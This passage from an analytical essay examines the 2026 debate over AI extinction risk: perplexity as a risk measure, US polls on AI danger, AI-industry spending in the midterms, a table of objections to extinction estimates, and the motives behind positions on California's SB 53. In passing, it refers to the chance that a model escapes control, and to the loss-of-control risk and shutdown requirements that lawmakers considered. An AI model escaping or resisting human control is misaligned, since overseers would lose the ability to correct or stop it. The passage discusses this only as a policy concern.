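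Anyone with access to the model and an agreed set of texts can repeat a perplexity measurement, which is a great advantage over p(doom). But people would still have to decide which score is too dangerous, and no theory connects a perplexity of 5 or 3 to the chance that a model escapes control. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's scores on 4 December and offered to cooperate. He warned that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. A company could keep its score steady while making its models far better at carrying out long tasks, the ability that worries people most.

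### Polls and the midterm elections

The public took the warnings more seriously than the president did. On 16 September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

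These results are weak evidence of how likely people think extinction is. Someone could reasonably call themselves concerned whether they put the chance at 1% or 50%. Quinnipiac also found that respondents were much more worried about people using AI to do harm than about AI itself threatening humanity. The 86% who want safety standards may therefore have been thinking more of criminals than of a rogue superintelligence.

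Opinion has also divided along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares September 2026 with 2023:

| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

Conservatives' concern stayed almost the same. It should have fallen if Trump and Sacks had persuaded them that the danger was imaginary. The figures can't rule out, however, that conservatives would have become as worried as liberals if Republican leaders had not dismissed the warnings. A second survey, taken a week after Trump's "hoax" post, found a similar gap, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)).

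In November the Democrats won control of Congress. AI played a part, mainly because voters in many places didn't want data centres near them. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that opposition to data centres helped shape several key races, while political funds that favour faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories. EPIC's *Tech Insider* (2026) gave a headline figure of 56% of people citing AI in their vote, but they could have been thinking of electricity bills or jobs as easily as extinction.

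AI and cryptocurrency funds spent a combined $250 million, and their overall record looked excellent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that they won races they would have won anyway, while most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. If a fund backs 90 candidates who win safe seats and 10 in close races, and 7 of those 10 lose, it can advertise a 93% success rate even though its money may have made no difference in the safe seats.

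The candidate the funds backed most heavily in the general election lost in South Carolina, and so did most of the Republicans they supported. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First, which campaigns for AI safeguards, calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Public First had an obvious interest in saying so. Republicans did badly in general, so many of these candidates might have lost even without the AI industry's support.

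The election supports the critics' argument that present harms deserve more attention, because voters responded to something happening in their own towns. It also counts against the claim that extinction talk pushes such harms aside, since data centres were a major issue in the vote even though the loudest extinction warnings so far had come just eight weeks earlier.

### Persuasion and convenience

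The table applies the three signs to each objection. It also includes the fear of losing the AI race, which was the reason presidents gave most readily, although it isn't an objection to extinction estimates.

| Objection | An official gave it as a reason | Governments or lawmakers changed a text to meet it | The other side accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers are made up | no clear case | no, since the laws never used such numbers | partly: some worried people want to drop p(doom) |
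| The estimates are too unreliable for policy | partly: Newsom asked for empirical analysis in 2024 | yes: SB 53 mostly requires disclosure | largely: both sides support disclosure and incident reports |
| Extinction is science fiction | yes: Bouverot in 2025, and Trump's "hoax" comes close | partly: the Paris declaration omits loss of control, but SB 53 includes it | no |
| Extinction talk distracts from present harms | partly: Kamala Harris in 2023 | partly: Paris gave more room to jobs and the environment | partly: joint letters to Congress cover both |
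| The warnings serve the companies | yes: Vance in 2025, Sacks in 2025 and 2026 | yes: SB 53 spares smaller companies its main duties | partly: Amodei would exempt smaller models |
| *Losing the AI race* | yes: Macron in 2025, Trump in 2026 | partly: federal testing stayed voluntary | partly: Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead |

Harris, then the US vice president, gave a speech in London on the day the Bletchley summit opened. She asked whether it isn't existential for an old man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. She wanted governments to deal with both kinds of danger, so she agreed that present harms need attention but not that extinction risk is a distraction. In 2026 the best-known advocates of the distraction objection were writers such as Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, rather than officials.

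The entry for smaller companies refers to SB 53's revenue threshold, which limits the law's most demanding requirements to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The threshold partly addresses the complaint that safety rules keep start-ups out of the market, though Sacks continued to raise it.

Some officials who repeat an objection have been persuaded by it, while others use it to defend a decision they have already made. Dates can help distinguish the two. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, some 20 months before he called extinction a hoax, so the events of September can't be the reason he opposed regulation. Consistency is another test, since a government that sincerely thought powerful AI posed no unusual danger would have had little reason to withdraw two models in June. The administration's replies also conflict,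 which people often tolerate when they have reached a conclusion for other reasons. Trump thought regulation would ruin the AI companies, while Sacks thought it would protect the largest ones.

The same tests are awkward for supporters of regulation. Sanders wanted to halt advanced AI before Hubinger published his number. The European Union already had an AI law when Virkkunen called for global rules, and similar rules elsewhere would reduce the disadvantage to its companies. Uuk's newsletter also reports criticism that the Commission was enforcing its own law too slowly and with too few resources, problems that a government that feared a catastrophe would presumably want to fix first.

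It is harder to tell which objections influenced Newsom. He vetoed SB 1047, asked experts for advice and then signed SB 53, which followed that advice. That sequence is consistent with wanting better evidence. But his veto message objected that SB 1047 applied only to the largest and most expensive models, and SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so that objection evidently wasn't decisive. The clearest difference between the bills is that SB 53 requires much less of the companies, most of which are based in California.

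Wiener made the largest concessions. To get SB 53 passed, he dropped the outside audits and the shutdown requirement he had fought for a year earlier. He may have decided that the evidence didn't yet justify them, or he may have feared that keeping them would lose votes or lead to another veto.
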